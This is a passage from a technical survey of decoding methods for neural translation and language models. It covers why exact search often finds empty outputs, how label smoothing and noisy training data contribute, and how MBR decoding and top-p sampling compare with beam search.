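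The survey *Neural Machine Translation* gives a German example. Greedy search returns "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat der Tory" (roughly, "her husband is a former Tory councillor"). A wide beam returns "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat", which leaves out the party. After "Stadtrat", the most probable next token is "der", so greedy search adds it and continues. The wide beam keeps both options, and the shorter sentence has the higher total probability.

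*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* reports Russian-to-English results at an extreme beam width. The last column shows results with a reward for each word, tuned separately for each width.

| Beam width | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | BLEU with word reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.5 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 |

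At a beam width of 1,000, 37.3% of the uncorrected outputs were empty, containing only the end mark. This suggested the mode itself might often be a bad translation, but even a very wide beam search cannot prove it has found the mode.

### An exact search for trained networks

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search that can. It works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of its output as a bound, γ.
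2. Starting from the empty prefix, try every possible next token, with the end mark first. Follow each extension as far as it goes before trying the next one (depth-first search).
3. Drop any prefix whose log-probability is below γ.
4. Whenever a complete output has a log-probability above γ, raise γ to that value.
5. When no prefixes are left, return the best complete output found.

The result is exact because adding tokens never raises a prefix's probability, so a prefix below γ cannot lead to an output above it. The order in which the search tries tokens affects only its speed. Trying the end mark first makes the search faster because it produces complete outputs early, which can raise γ.

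In the earlier example with the words "yes" and "ok", greedy search returns "yes yes" with probability 0.20, which can serve as the first bound. Depth-first search drops the empty output (0.10), "yes" plus the end mark (0.15) and "yes ok" (0.15), which all fall below that bound. It then explores "ok" (0.40), drops "ok" plus the end mark (0.04) and "ok yes" (0.08), and finds "ok ok" at 0.28. No other candidates remain, so "ok ok" is the mode. The search needs five network evaluations, compared with seven for a full enumeration.

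On some networks, this search would never stop. Chen and colleagues' network can write only "a" or the end mark, and a string of a's keeps a probability above 0.86 however long it gets, while the best complete output has a probability of 0.119. On their translation models, however, Stahlberg and Byrne did not need a time limit.

### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne translated a test set of 2,169 English news sentences into German with a standard transformer.

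| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. This happened most often with long sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still left search errors in 53.6% of sentences.

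The paper gives the length of the exact outputs as 0.06 of the reference length, but 0.06 was probably BLEU's penalty for short output, which corresponds to a length ratio of about 0.26. The length ratio cannot have been 0.06, because the penalty would then have pushed the BLEU score to almost zero.

When the mode was not empty, beam search with a width of 10 missed it for about one in eight sentences, and greedy search missed it for nearly half. Beam search never returned an empty output, so it made an error on every sentence with an empty mode. Those sentences account for 51.8 of its 57.7 percentage points of error, and sentences with a non-empty mode account for the other 5.9.

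Other networks had the same problem, including a recurrent network (LSTM) and a convolutional one (SliceNet).

| Model | Empty modes | Search errors, beam width 10 | BLEU, beam width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| Transformer, large | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |
| LSTM | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |
| SliceNet | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |

The large transformer was a highly tuned competition system, yet its most probable output was still empty for a quarter of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that neural translation depends on "just the right amount of beam search errors". Chang and Collins had called the search errors of Moses benign because removing them changed little, but in neural translation these errors were essential, since they hid a serious model error.

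### Why the search could finish

Exact decoding is NP-hard in the worst case, but these searches finished because a short output with a fairly high probability sharply limits the prefixes left to consider. Once a search finds an output of probability p, it has to consider at most 1/p prefixes of each length. In a translation example from *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, the empty output has a log-probability of −10.1, which is a probability of about 1 in 24,000, so the limit is about 24,000 prefixes of each length.

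The same error therefore made the mode both useless and easy to find. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out short outputs, the bound became looser and the search much slower. They stopped any search that took more than a day for one sentence on one processor. Their results with length constraints cover only part of the test set, presumably because the other sentences exceeded this limit.

One experiment required every output to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, which ruled out the empty output. It covered 73.0% of the test set. Many outputs were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the model's bias toward short outputs was not limited to the empty one.

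Further experiments covered 48.3% of the test set. These sentences were easier than average, as beam search scored 37.0 on them compared with 30.3 on the full set.

| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Beam width 30 | 36.7 | 0.98 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, same length as the output of beam width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, same length as the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
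| Beam width 10, length normalisation | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Beam width 30, length normalisation | 36.3 | 1.04 |
| Exact, length normalisation | 36.4 | 1.03 |

When the length was fixed, exact search produced translations as good as those from beam search. The model therefore ranked translations of equal length reasonably well, but it ranked translations of different lengths poorly.

Exact search with length normalisation needs a separate bound for each length. Suppose beam search finds an output of 9 tokens with a log-probability of −5. The method adds 1 to every length to avoid dividing by zero, so the average log-probability is −5/10 = −0.5. An output of 19 tokens scores higher if its log-probability is above −10. The search must therefore follow prefixes with probabilities as low as 0.00005, whereas without normalisation it could drop any prefix with a probability below 0.007.

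In the last row of the table, exact search with length normalisation still scored below plain beam search of width 10. Beam search with length normalisation scored slightly lower still, at 36.3, so the drop seems to come from the normalisation, which made the outputs a little too long, and not from removing the search errors. Stahlberg and Byrne instead took the result as a sign that length normalisation does not repair the model.

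### Why short outputs win

Researchers have looked at how models are trained to explain why the most probable output can be empty. An output's probability falls with every token, but this doesn't fully explain the problem, because a well-trained model could make the end mark so improbable at the first position that a longer output would always be more probable than the empty one.

Sountsov and Sarawagi point to local normalisation, which means that the probabilities of the next token add up to 1 at every step. Consider a correct output of many tokens and a wrong output that consists of a single token. The log-probability of the correct output minus that of the wrong one is

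m = m_L + m_R

where m_L is the difference at the first token and m_R is the sum of the log-probabilities of all later tokens in the correct output. Training only has to make m_L positive to separate the two outputs at the first step, and it gains little from raising m_L much further. But m_R is always negative and tends to fall as the output gets longer. If m_L is 3 and each later token has a log-probability of −0.4, the wrong output wins once the correct one has eight more tokens.

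They tested this on artificial sequences. With probability 0.4, a sequence was a single 0. With probability 0.6, it began with 1 and continued, and the remaining tokens were then all 1 with probability 0.9. The most probable long sequence therefore had probability 0.54 at any length, compared with 0.40 for the short one. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), a locally normalised model learned the correct difference. With a moderate penalty, it ranked the short sequence above all sequences of more than two tokens. A model that normalised over whole sequences kept the right order, but is practical only when the outputs come from a fixed list, such as approved chat replies.

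*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* calls the same weakness label bias. If a model gives a prefix too much probability, it cannot correct this later, because the probabilities of all continuations must add up to 1. Suppose a word-by-word system translates "un hélicoptère" and gives "a" probability 0.6 and "an" 0.4. "A" can be followed by "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", and each of these translations might get 0.2. "An" can be followed only by "autogyro", so "an autogyro" gets the full 0.4 and is the most probable output.

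The end mark is an extreme case, because no later token can follow it and lower the output's probability. The correct translation is more probable than the empty one only if the product of all its token probabilities is higher than the end mark's probability at the first step. In the example about the rowers, the correct translation falls below the empty one by the third step. A narrow beam still avoids the empty output, because the end mark is only the 622nd most probable first token.

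A locally normalised model need not make this mistake. Sountsov and Sarawagi note that with unlimited data and a large enough network, it would learn the right probabilities for outputs of every length. Their argument explains why small errors in training hurt long outputs most.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed all empty sentences from their English-German training data, so the model was never trained on an empty translation. They identified two more specific causes of empty outputs. One is label smoothing, a common training technique that sets the target probability of the correct token to, say, 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. In their German-to-English model, it lowered the average log-probability of a correct token from −0.40 to −0.51. At those averages, the log-probability of a 20-word translation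 falls from −8.0 to −10.2, while that of the empty output fell only from −8.94 to −9.41, so smoothing can be enough to make the empty output more probable.

The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same mark, which is correct so often that the network never gives it a very low probability, even at the first position. Without smoothing, the least probable first token in the German-to-English model had a log-probability of −27.5, far below the end mark's −8.94. Shi and colleagues therefore gave each sentence length its own end mark. The table shows the share of empty outputs for 200 test sentences in each direction.

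| Direction | No label smoothing | Label smoothing | Label smoothing and separate end marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 43.0% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| English to German | 42.5% | 52.5% | 2.0% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese to Japanese | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Using separate end marks nearly eliminated empty outputs, but German-to-English translations were still 26% shorter than the references. These results came from beam search with a width of 512, so exact search might have found more cases where the most probable output was empty.

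The language pairs differed because translation length was harder to predict in the English and German data, and a model gives more probability to lengths absent from its training data when length is harder to predict. When Shi and colleagues kept only sentence pairs with the more common combinations of source and target length, the share of empty English-to-German outputs fell from 42.5% to 20.0%. A stricter filter reduced it to 1.0%.

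### Copies in the training data

A model can also learn bad outputs from bad examples. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the sentence pairs in two standard training sets, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source sentence. Their English-to-French model copied 2.6% of sentences with greedy search and 3.5% with a beam width of 20.

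They then added copies to clean data. When 1% of the training examples were copies, the BLEU score at a beam width of 20 fell by 3.3 points. When 10% were copies, the score more than halved at every width except 1 (greedy search). *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports a similar test in which training on data with about 10% copies led beam search to produce about 50% copies.

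Ott and colleagues used the probabilities of single tokens to explain why wide beams can output a copy of the source sentence. The model gives the first copied word a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in the training data. After about three copied words, it is almost certain that the rest will be a copy too, so the remaining tokens barely lower the probability of the whole output. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first word, but a wide beam keeps it long enough for it to become more probable than the real translations. However, copies are about as long as the source, so they cannot explain why outputs become too short.

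### Many valid answers

A copy of the source sentence or an empty output can be the most probable output even when its probability is low, because the probability of a correct translation is divided among many wordings. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with repeated random draws that each give A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. The most probable sequence of 100 draws is all A's, but it comes up only about once in five billion attempts. Almost every sequence drawn contains around 80 A's, and there are so many such sequences that each one is very improbable.

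Translation models also spread their probability over many outputs. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each sentence from their English-to-French model, which together covered only 24.9% of the probability. The five outputs of a narrow beam search covered 14.6%.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that under these conditions even a perfect model can have a bad mode. Suppose N valid outputs are equally probable, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of M bad outputs instead, also with equal probability. Each valid output then has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M, so the bad ones are more probable if

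ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

If there are 10 possible bad outputs and a short sentence has 20 valid translations, more than a third of the training examples must be bad for the most probable output to be bad. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which has perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ valid versions, a fraction of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. So if one abstract in a trillion is bad, the most probable output of a perfectly trained model is bad, even though only about one sample in a trillion would be.

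Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling error, a sampled story has ten errors on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any error.

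If the number of valid answers affects the quality of the most probable output, tasks with fewer valid answers should have better most probable outputs. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using the same transformer design for both. It measured a sentence's uncertainty as the average number of word edits needed to turn one human reference into another, divided by the average reference length. Translation had much higher uncertainty than grammar correction at every sentence length.

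| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Quality as the beam widens | peaks at width 4, then drops sharply | levels off at about width 10 |
| Search errors | over 20% of sentences even at width 500 | none above width 10 |
| Sentences for which exact search needed at most 1,000 network evaluations | about 50% | nearly 100% |

For some translations, exact search needed 100,000 evaluations or more, but it always finished within a million. On average, the grammar model gave 40% of the probability to a single output. Exact search can be fast in grammar correction because the mode is a good answer with a high probability, and in translation because the bound often comes from an empty output that is improbable but still more probable than every real translation.

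Within each task, more uncertain sentences also tended to have more search errors and take longer to search exactly, but the correlations were weak (0.18 to 0.24). The link between uncertainty and the share of probability covered by the best 100 outputs was stronger. In translation, that share tended to be smaller for more uncertain sentences, with a correlation of −0.53.

The two tasks differ in more than the number of valid answers, which weakens the comparison. For instance, a corrected sentence is usually about as long as the original. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (Riley and Chiang, 2022) therefore varied the uncertainty within a single task. Riley and Chiang trained transformers to translate German and Chinese talks into English, but shortened each source sentence to 90% of its length, 80% and so on down to nothing. The target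 sentences stayed complete, so the shorter the source, the more outputs were valid.

Output length depended more on beam size as more of the source was removed. When little of the source remained, greedy search produced outputs that were far too long and often repeated the same phrase, while wide beams produced outputs that were far too short. With the full source, the outputs had almost no repetition and were only slightly short. Riley and Chiang also drew 1,000 samples for each sentence, and these showed no repetition and hardly any length bias at any setting. The repetition and length bias were therefore properties of the most probable outputs, not of the distribution as a whole.

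This supports the idea that having many valid answers makes the most probable output worse, but how widely probability is spread does not fully explain the effect. Label smoothing also spreads probability out, and Riley and Chiang found that it had very little effect on length or repetition. Shi and colleagues had measured a larger effect with a beam of 512, where label smoothing increased empty outputs by about ten percentage points for English and German.

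### The modes of larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues applied Stahlberg and Byrne's search to models with up to seven billion parameters. A transformer stores vectors for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a depth-first search that keeps a full copy at every step soon runs out of memory. Yoshida and colleagues kept only the newest token's vectors at each step and rebuilt the full set when the search returned to try another branch. This let them search LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta, on a single graphics processor. They also searched Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had trained to follow instructions.

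| Model | Task | Inputs | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese-to-English translation | 2,002 sentences | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | writing the last sentence of a story | 1,571 stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | answering instructions | 1,000 prompts | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | answering instructions | 1,000 prompts | 16.0% |
| Guanaco | answering instructions | 1,000 prompts | 7.7% |

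The number of Chinese sentences comes from Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), which covers the same experiments. LLaMA-7B gave the empty answer a typical probability of 0.00011, so sampling would produce one about once in 9,000 attempts. The empty answer was still the most probable answer to most prompts. Training on instructions lowered the typical probability to 0.000018 for Alpaca and 0.0000025 for Guanaco.

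The larger models also had bad modes that were not empty. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often just part of the prompt. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty modes for open-ended questions. This fits the explanation based on many valid answers. In translation, the empty output became less probable as the source sentence got longer, but much more slowly than any single correct translation did, which also fits that explanation.

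The models could still contain errors despite these results. The story data contained little noise, yet the GPT-2 model gave the empty ending a probability of about 0.0004 to 0.0005. Yoshida and colleagues call this a clear model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

To find out which outputs are most probable after the empty one, they searched for the most probable output of a given length. This search is slow for the same reason that Stahlberg and Byrne's constrained runs were, so they stopped at 12 tokens. The table shows their results for a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand.

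| Most probable translation | Length in tokens | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | any | −7.91 |
| Four people died | 4 | −9.22 |
| Four people were killed. | 6 | −9.77 |
| In Thailand, four people died. | 8 | −10.37 |
| A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 10 | −10.63 |
| The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 12 | −9.60 |

The complete translation in the last row is more probable than those of 6, 8 and 10 tokens, but the empty output is still about five times as probable as the complete translation. For both the translation model and the story model, outputs of a fixed length were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length left room for a full sentence. This agrees with Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that exact search does no harm when the length is fixed.

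For longer outputs, Yoshida and colleagues changed beam search instead. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a prefix will lead to an output with a desired property, such as a certain length, and added the logarithm of this estimate to the prefix's score. They compared this with a beam search that forbids the end mark until the output reaches the required length, then forces it. With a beam width of 5 and outputs required to match the reference translation's length, the search with the classifier found a more probable translation for 62.5% of the Chinese sentences and a less probable one for 26.4%. Its translations were also closer in meaning to the references, according to an automatic measure.

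With LLaMA-7B, the guided search looked for answers that a separate rating model scored highly. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred its answers in 55.0% of cases and those of ordinary beam search in 30.5%. Part of the gain came from avoiding empty answers. But when ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer, the rating model still scored the guided search's answer higher in 59.9% of cases and the ordinary one higher in 19%.

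## 2019 to 2026: from the most probable text to other aims

If a translation model's most probable output is often empty, finding the most probable text can't be why beam search works well. In 2020, one group of researchers looked for a property of good text that beam search might favour by accident. Another argued that no single output, however probable, adequately represents what a model has learned.

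### Evenly spread information

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a predictable token has a surprisal near 0. The surprisals of all the tokens add up to the negative log-probability of the text, so MAP decoding searches for the text with the lowest total. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, proposed that beam search also tends to spread the surprisal evenly over the text.

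They took this idea from the uniform information density hypothesis in cognitive science, which holds that speakers choosing between wordings of a message prefer the one that spreads its information most evenly. For example, "that" is optional in "How big is the family that you cook for?" Without it, a listener learns from the word "you" both that a new clause has begun and what it begins with. Including "that" spreads this information over two words.

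To connect the hypothesis with beam search, Meister and colleagues added a penalty R(y) to the usual objective:

y* = argmax [log p(y | x) − λ · R(y)]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives MAP decoding. For greedy search, the penalty is

R(y) = ∑ₜ (uₜ(yₜ) − min uₜ)²

where uₜ(yₜ) is the surprisal of the token chosen at step t, and min uₜ is the lowest surprisal of any token at that step. The penalty is 0 if every token is the most probable one at its step. Meister and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the best output under this objective is the output of greedy search. A similar penalty on sets of k hypotheses gives beam search of width k.

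In the earlier example with "yes" and "ok", the mode "ok ok" has a log-probability of −1.273, and greedy search's output "yes yes" has −1.609. "Ok" is slightly less probable than "yes" at the first step, which gives "ok ok" a penalty of 0.050. "Yes yes" has no penalty, but it scores higher than "ok ok" only if λ is above about 6.8.

A much smaller λ is enough to rule out an empty output. Suppose the empty output has a log-probability of −10, while a full translation has −10.2 and uses the most probable token at every step, so it has no penalty. If the best first token has a surprisal of 0.5, the penalty for the empty output is (10 − 0.5)² = 90.25, and the full translation scores higher for any λ above about 0.002. A moderate λ can therefore exclude empty outputs without making the search greedy.

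Meister and colleagues tested the objective with exact search on a German-to-English and an English-to-French model. As they strengthened the greedy penalty, exact search's BLEU score rose until it was close to beam search's score at its best width. Outputs with more even surprisal also had higher BLEU scores. The researchers then added penalties to beam search. The table gives BLEU scores for 1,000 English sentences translated into French.

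| Score used by the search | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 36.42 | 36.30 | 32.83 | 14.66 |
| Length normalisation | 36.02 | 35.94 | 35.80 | 35.11 |
| Several penalties combined | 36.69 | 36.65 | 36.48 | 36.35 |

The penalties almost removed the decline at large beam widths. Length normalisation, an older correction, also prevented most of it, so the penalties' advantage was only 0.7 to 1.2 points.

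The proof is weak evidence for the theory, because the penalty is defined by how far an output departs from the choices of greedy search. The experiments are better evidence, but they support a narrower claim. Two of the penalties measured evenness directly, one by the variance of the surprisals and the other by the differences between neighbouring tokens. These two worked least well. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because they don't also penalise high surprisal. As defined, the variance penalty can't rule out an empty output, because its single token has a variance of 0. Avoiding very improbable tokens seems to be what helps, and a text without them has fairly even surprisal anyway, because surprisal can't fall below 0.

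The hypothesis about human speakers also concerns different wordings of the same message, but an empty translation conveys no message. Meister and colleagues assume that the probable outputs for one source sentence have roughly the same content, which is reasonable for full translations but not for empty ones. Their account offers a reason why narrow beams work well, but it does not explain why models give empty outputs so much probability, which they did not set out to do.

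### The mode as a summary of the model

Eikema and Aziz argued that researchers had been blaming translation models for faults of MAP decoding. For example, if a model's most probable translation is too short, that does not show that the model underestimates length in general, because even its most probable translation may be rare. They trained transformers to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English, and drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence. The table shows their results on standard test sets, with ranges across the translation directions.

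| | German | Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the probability covered by the samples | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differed | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences for which the samples included the beam search output | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

Model uncertainty was lower for sentences similar to the training data, where the samples covered 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability on average. Empty outputs were rare in all cases. On the test sets, 2.8% to 33.3% of sentences, depending on the translation direction, had any empty outputs among their samples, usually only one in 1,000.

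Eikema and Aziz also compared samples, beam search outputs and human translations of sentences not used in training. The samples were about as long as the human translations and had mostly similar statistics for single words and word pairs. The beam search outputs were shorter in almost all translation directions and differed more from the training data in word choice and word order. As in Riley and Chiang's experiment, the length bias therefore came from searching for probable outputs.

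They also rejected label bias as an explanation for short outputs. In their view, it affects models that must commit to an output before receiving the whole input, whereas a translation model has the full source sentence at every step.

Their argument shows that a useful model can have a useless mode, but it does not explain why beam search works. The beam search output was also rare, yet it was much better than a typical sample. For German test sentences, beam search scored 37.1 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that also works for individual sentences, while single samples averaged 23.6.

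A low probability does not make an output bad, either. The 12-token translation of the headline about Thailand was good, although its probability was only about 1 in 15,000. Yoshida agrees that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but blames bad modes on noise in the training data.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

As an alternative, Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which chooses the output that is most similar, on average, to everything the model might write. It needs a utility function u(y, h), which measures how good the candidate h would be if y were the correct text. The best candidate is

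y* = argmax ∑ᵧ p(y | x) · u(y, h), over all candidates h

Suppose a model has only three possible outputs for "heute regnet es", with the invented probabilities in the table. The utility in this example is twice the number of words two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both, or 1 if both are empty. "It is raining today" and "it rains today" share two words and have seven in total, so their utility is 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

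| Candidate | Probability | Utility if the correct text is empty | Utility if it is "it is raining today" | Utility if it is "it rains today" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| it is raining today | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| it rains today | 0.25 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.45 |

MAP decoding returns the empty output. MBR decoding returns "it is raining today", because the two real translations resemble each other and the empty output resembles neither. If the utility were 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, each candidate's expected utility would equal its probability, and MBR decoding would also return the mode. MAP decoding is therefore a special case of MBR decoding in which a translation that differs by even one word gets a utility of 0. Brown and colleagues had made the same assumption in 1993.

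Exact MBR decoding is also intractable, since it requires a sum over all outputs for every candidate. Eikema and Aziz approximate it by drawing S samples y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ˢ⁾ and using them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the correct text:

y* = argmax (1/S) · ∑ₛ u(y⁽ˢ⁾, h), over the sampled candidates h

This avoids searching through prefixes but requires S² comparisons for S samples, or 900 for the 30 they used. They used METEOR both as the utility function and to score the results. The last column shows the score they would get by using the reference to pick the best of the 30 samples.

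| Test sentences | Single sample | Beam search | MBR | Best of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

MBR decoding did much better than single samples everywhere, but for German it remained below beam search. For Nepali and Sinhala, it beat beam search on average. Eikema and Aziz describe this advantage as consistent, but in their results MBR decoding scored slightly below beam search when translating test sentences from either language into English. The comparison also favours MBR decoding, because it chose its outputs with the same measure used to score them.

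Researchers had used the method before neural translation, in speech recognition by 2000 and in machine translation by 2004. Earlier attempts with neural models took their candidates from beam search and needed very wide beams. Eikema and Aziz suspect the beams had to be wide because they contain the most probable outputs, which may be rare and poor, rather than a fair sample of the distribution.

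### Sampling takes over for open-ended text

The search for probable text failed more visibly in stories and conversations, which have far more valid continuations than a sentence has translations. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that beam search with the language model GPT-2 produced degenerate text. Such text typically repeats phrases and uses bland wording. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* says that greedy search falls into loops because each probable token changes the context so that the same choice becomes likely again.

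Plain sampling has the opposite weakness. A model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, and the many implausible ones may together have about 3% at each step. A program that samples 500 tokens from this full distribution is then almost certain to pick at least one implausible token. The model bases every later token partly on that one, so one bad choice can spoil the rest of the text.

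The usual remedy is to remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. GPT-2's developers used it, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits it with much of that model's success at writing stories. But a fixed k can be too large at some positions and too small at others. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability belongs to one token and the other k − 1 are mistakes, whereas after "The story begins with", the same k may exclude many good words.

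Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling, in which the number of tokens kept varies by position. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p, often between 0.9 and 0.95. If four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and p is 0.9, it keeps the first three and rescales their probabilities to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

Meister and colleagues point out that both methods, like beam search, remove tokens with high surprisal, so they should also spread information more evenly through a text. Typical sampling, a later method, applies this idea more directly by keeping tokens whose surprisal is close to the average at that position. It can therefore exclude the most probable token if that token's surprisal is too far below the average. Fewer systems use typical sampling than top-p sampling.

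*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (September 2026) states that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use top-p sampling by default in theirs. But greedy search is still common. Wang and colleagues note that Google used it in its report on the Gemini models and that many companies offer it through their programming interfaces.

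### What chat models and their servers use

Some companies have begun to withdraw developers' control over sampling. In its 2025 migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told developers to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* instead describes an effort setting, which controls how deeply the model thinks.

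Google made a similar change. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results in complex mathematics and reasoning. Lower temperatures bring sampling closer to greedy search, so the looping is the same fault that earlier researchers saw in GPT-2. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model's servers ignore any custom temperature, top-k or top-p. Such pages describe what developers can change, but not which values the companies use internally, so outsiders can't easily confirm that top-p sampling is still the default.

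Software for running open models shows the decline of beam search more clearly. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, planned to remove beam search from the core of its new version and emulate it outside the core. Its 2026 documentation still lists beam search as a separate module. In *Deprecation of the best_of Sampling Parameter in vLLM V1*, developer WoosukKwon also proposed dropping an option that drew several samples and returned the most probable one, partly because few people used it.

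Wide beams are slow in vLLM. According to a reply in the project's forum, under the title *I try to change the beam size when using beam search*, the program generates 2k candidates at each step for a beam of width k. Each hypothesis has only one extension that ends the text, so at least k candidates are always unfinished and the search can continue. More candidates require more computation, memory and sorting, and the work outside the core engine slows the search further.

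Another, more basic reason is probably hardware capacity. Extra hypotheses take little extra time only if the hardware has capacity to spare. A busy chat server already fills its processors with requests from many users, so a beam of width 5 uses capacity that could serve several other people.

Some such software still supports beam search, though. In October 2025, a developer with the username stnie (2025) added it to a newer component of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, another program for running language models, and noted that its speed still needed to improve.

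### Translation in many languages

Wang and colleagues still consider beam search suitable for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, but less so for dialogue and stories. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* adds speech recognition to the suitable tasks and gives the broader reason that their input largely determines the output.

Most research on beam width in translation covered only a few languages with plenty of training data. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on 997 sentences, with 124 target languages. They used NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, and Tower+, a language model with 9 billion parameters adapted for translation. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures the overlap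 of short character sequences and suits languages with many word endings better than BLEU does.

When NLLB-200 translated from English, about half the languages benefited from the widest beam. The best width varied so much that Hirak and colleagues question using one width for all languages. They then tried to predict the gain from widening the beam from 1 to 7, using 364 language pairs and features such as the amount of text available in the target language, its word order and the variety of its word forms.

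These features explained 53% of the variation in how much more probable the translations became, but only 9% of the variation in how much their quality improved. The gain in probability was larger for languages with little available text, for those with more varied word forms, and for those that tend to put the main word of a phrase last. For Tower+, it was also larger for languages outside the set its developers had trained it to translate. The more probable translations that a narrow beam misses are therefore not reliably better. The study tested beam widths only up to 7, so it can't show at what width quality begins to fall in each language.

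### Lists of probable outputs

In recommendation, the user wants several good outputs instead of one. A language model receives a list of the books or products a person has chosen and generates the title of the next one. Beam search with a width of 10, for example, gives ten titles to recommend.

Search errors do harm here. *BEAR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined correct items that a trained model ranked among its ten most probable, and found that beam search with a width of 10 lost 88% of them on a dataset of books and 84% on one of toys. In the paper's example with a width of 2, the possible first words are "A" (0.45), "The" (0.30) and "Bocchi" (0.25). The search drops "Bocchi" at once, although "Bocchi the Rock!" is the most probable title, at 0.23. A first word such as "The" has a high probability because many titles share it, even when each of those titles is improbable.

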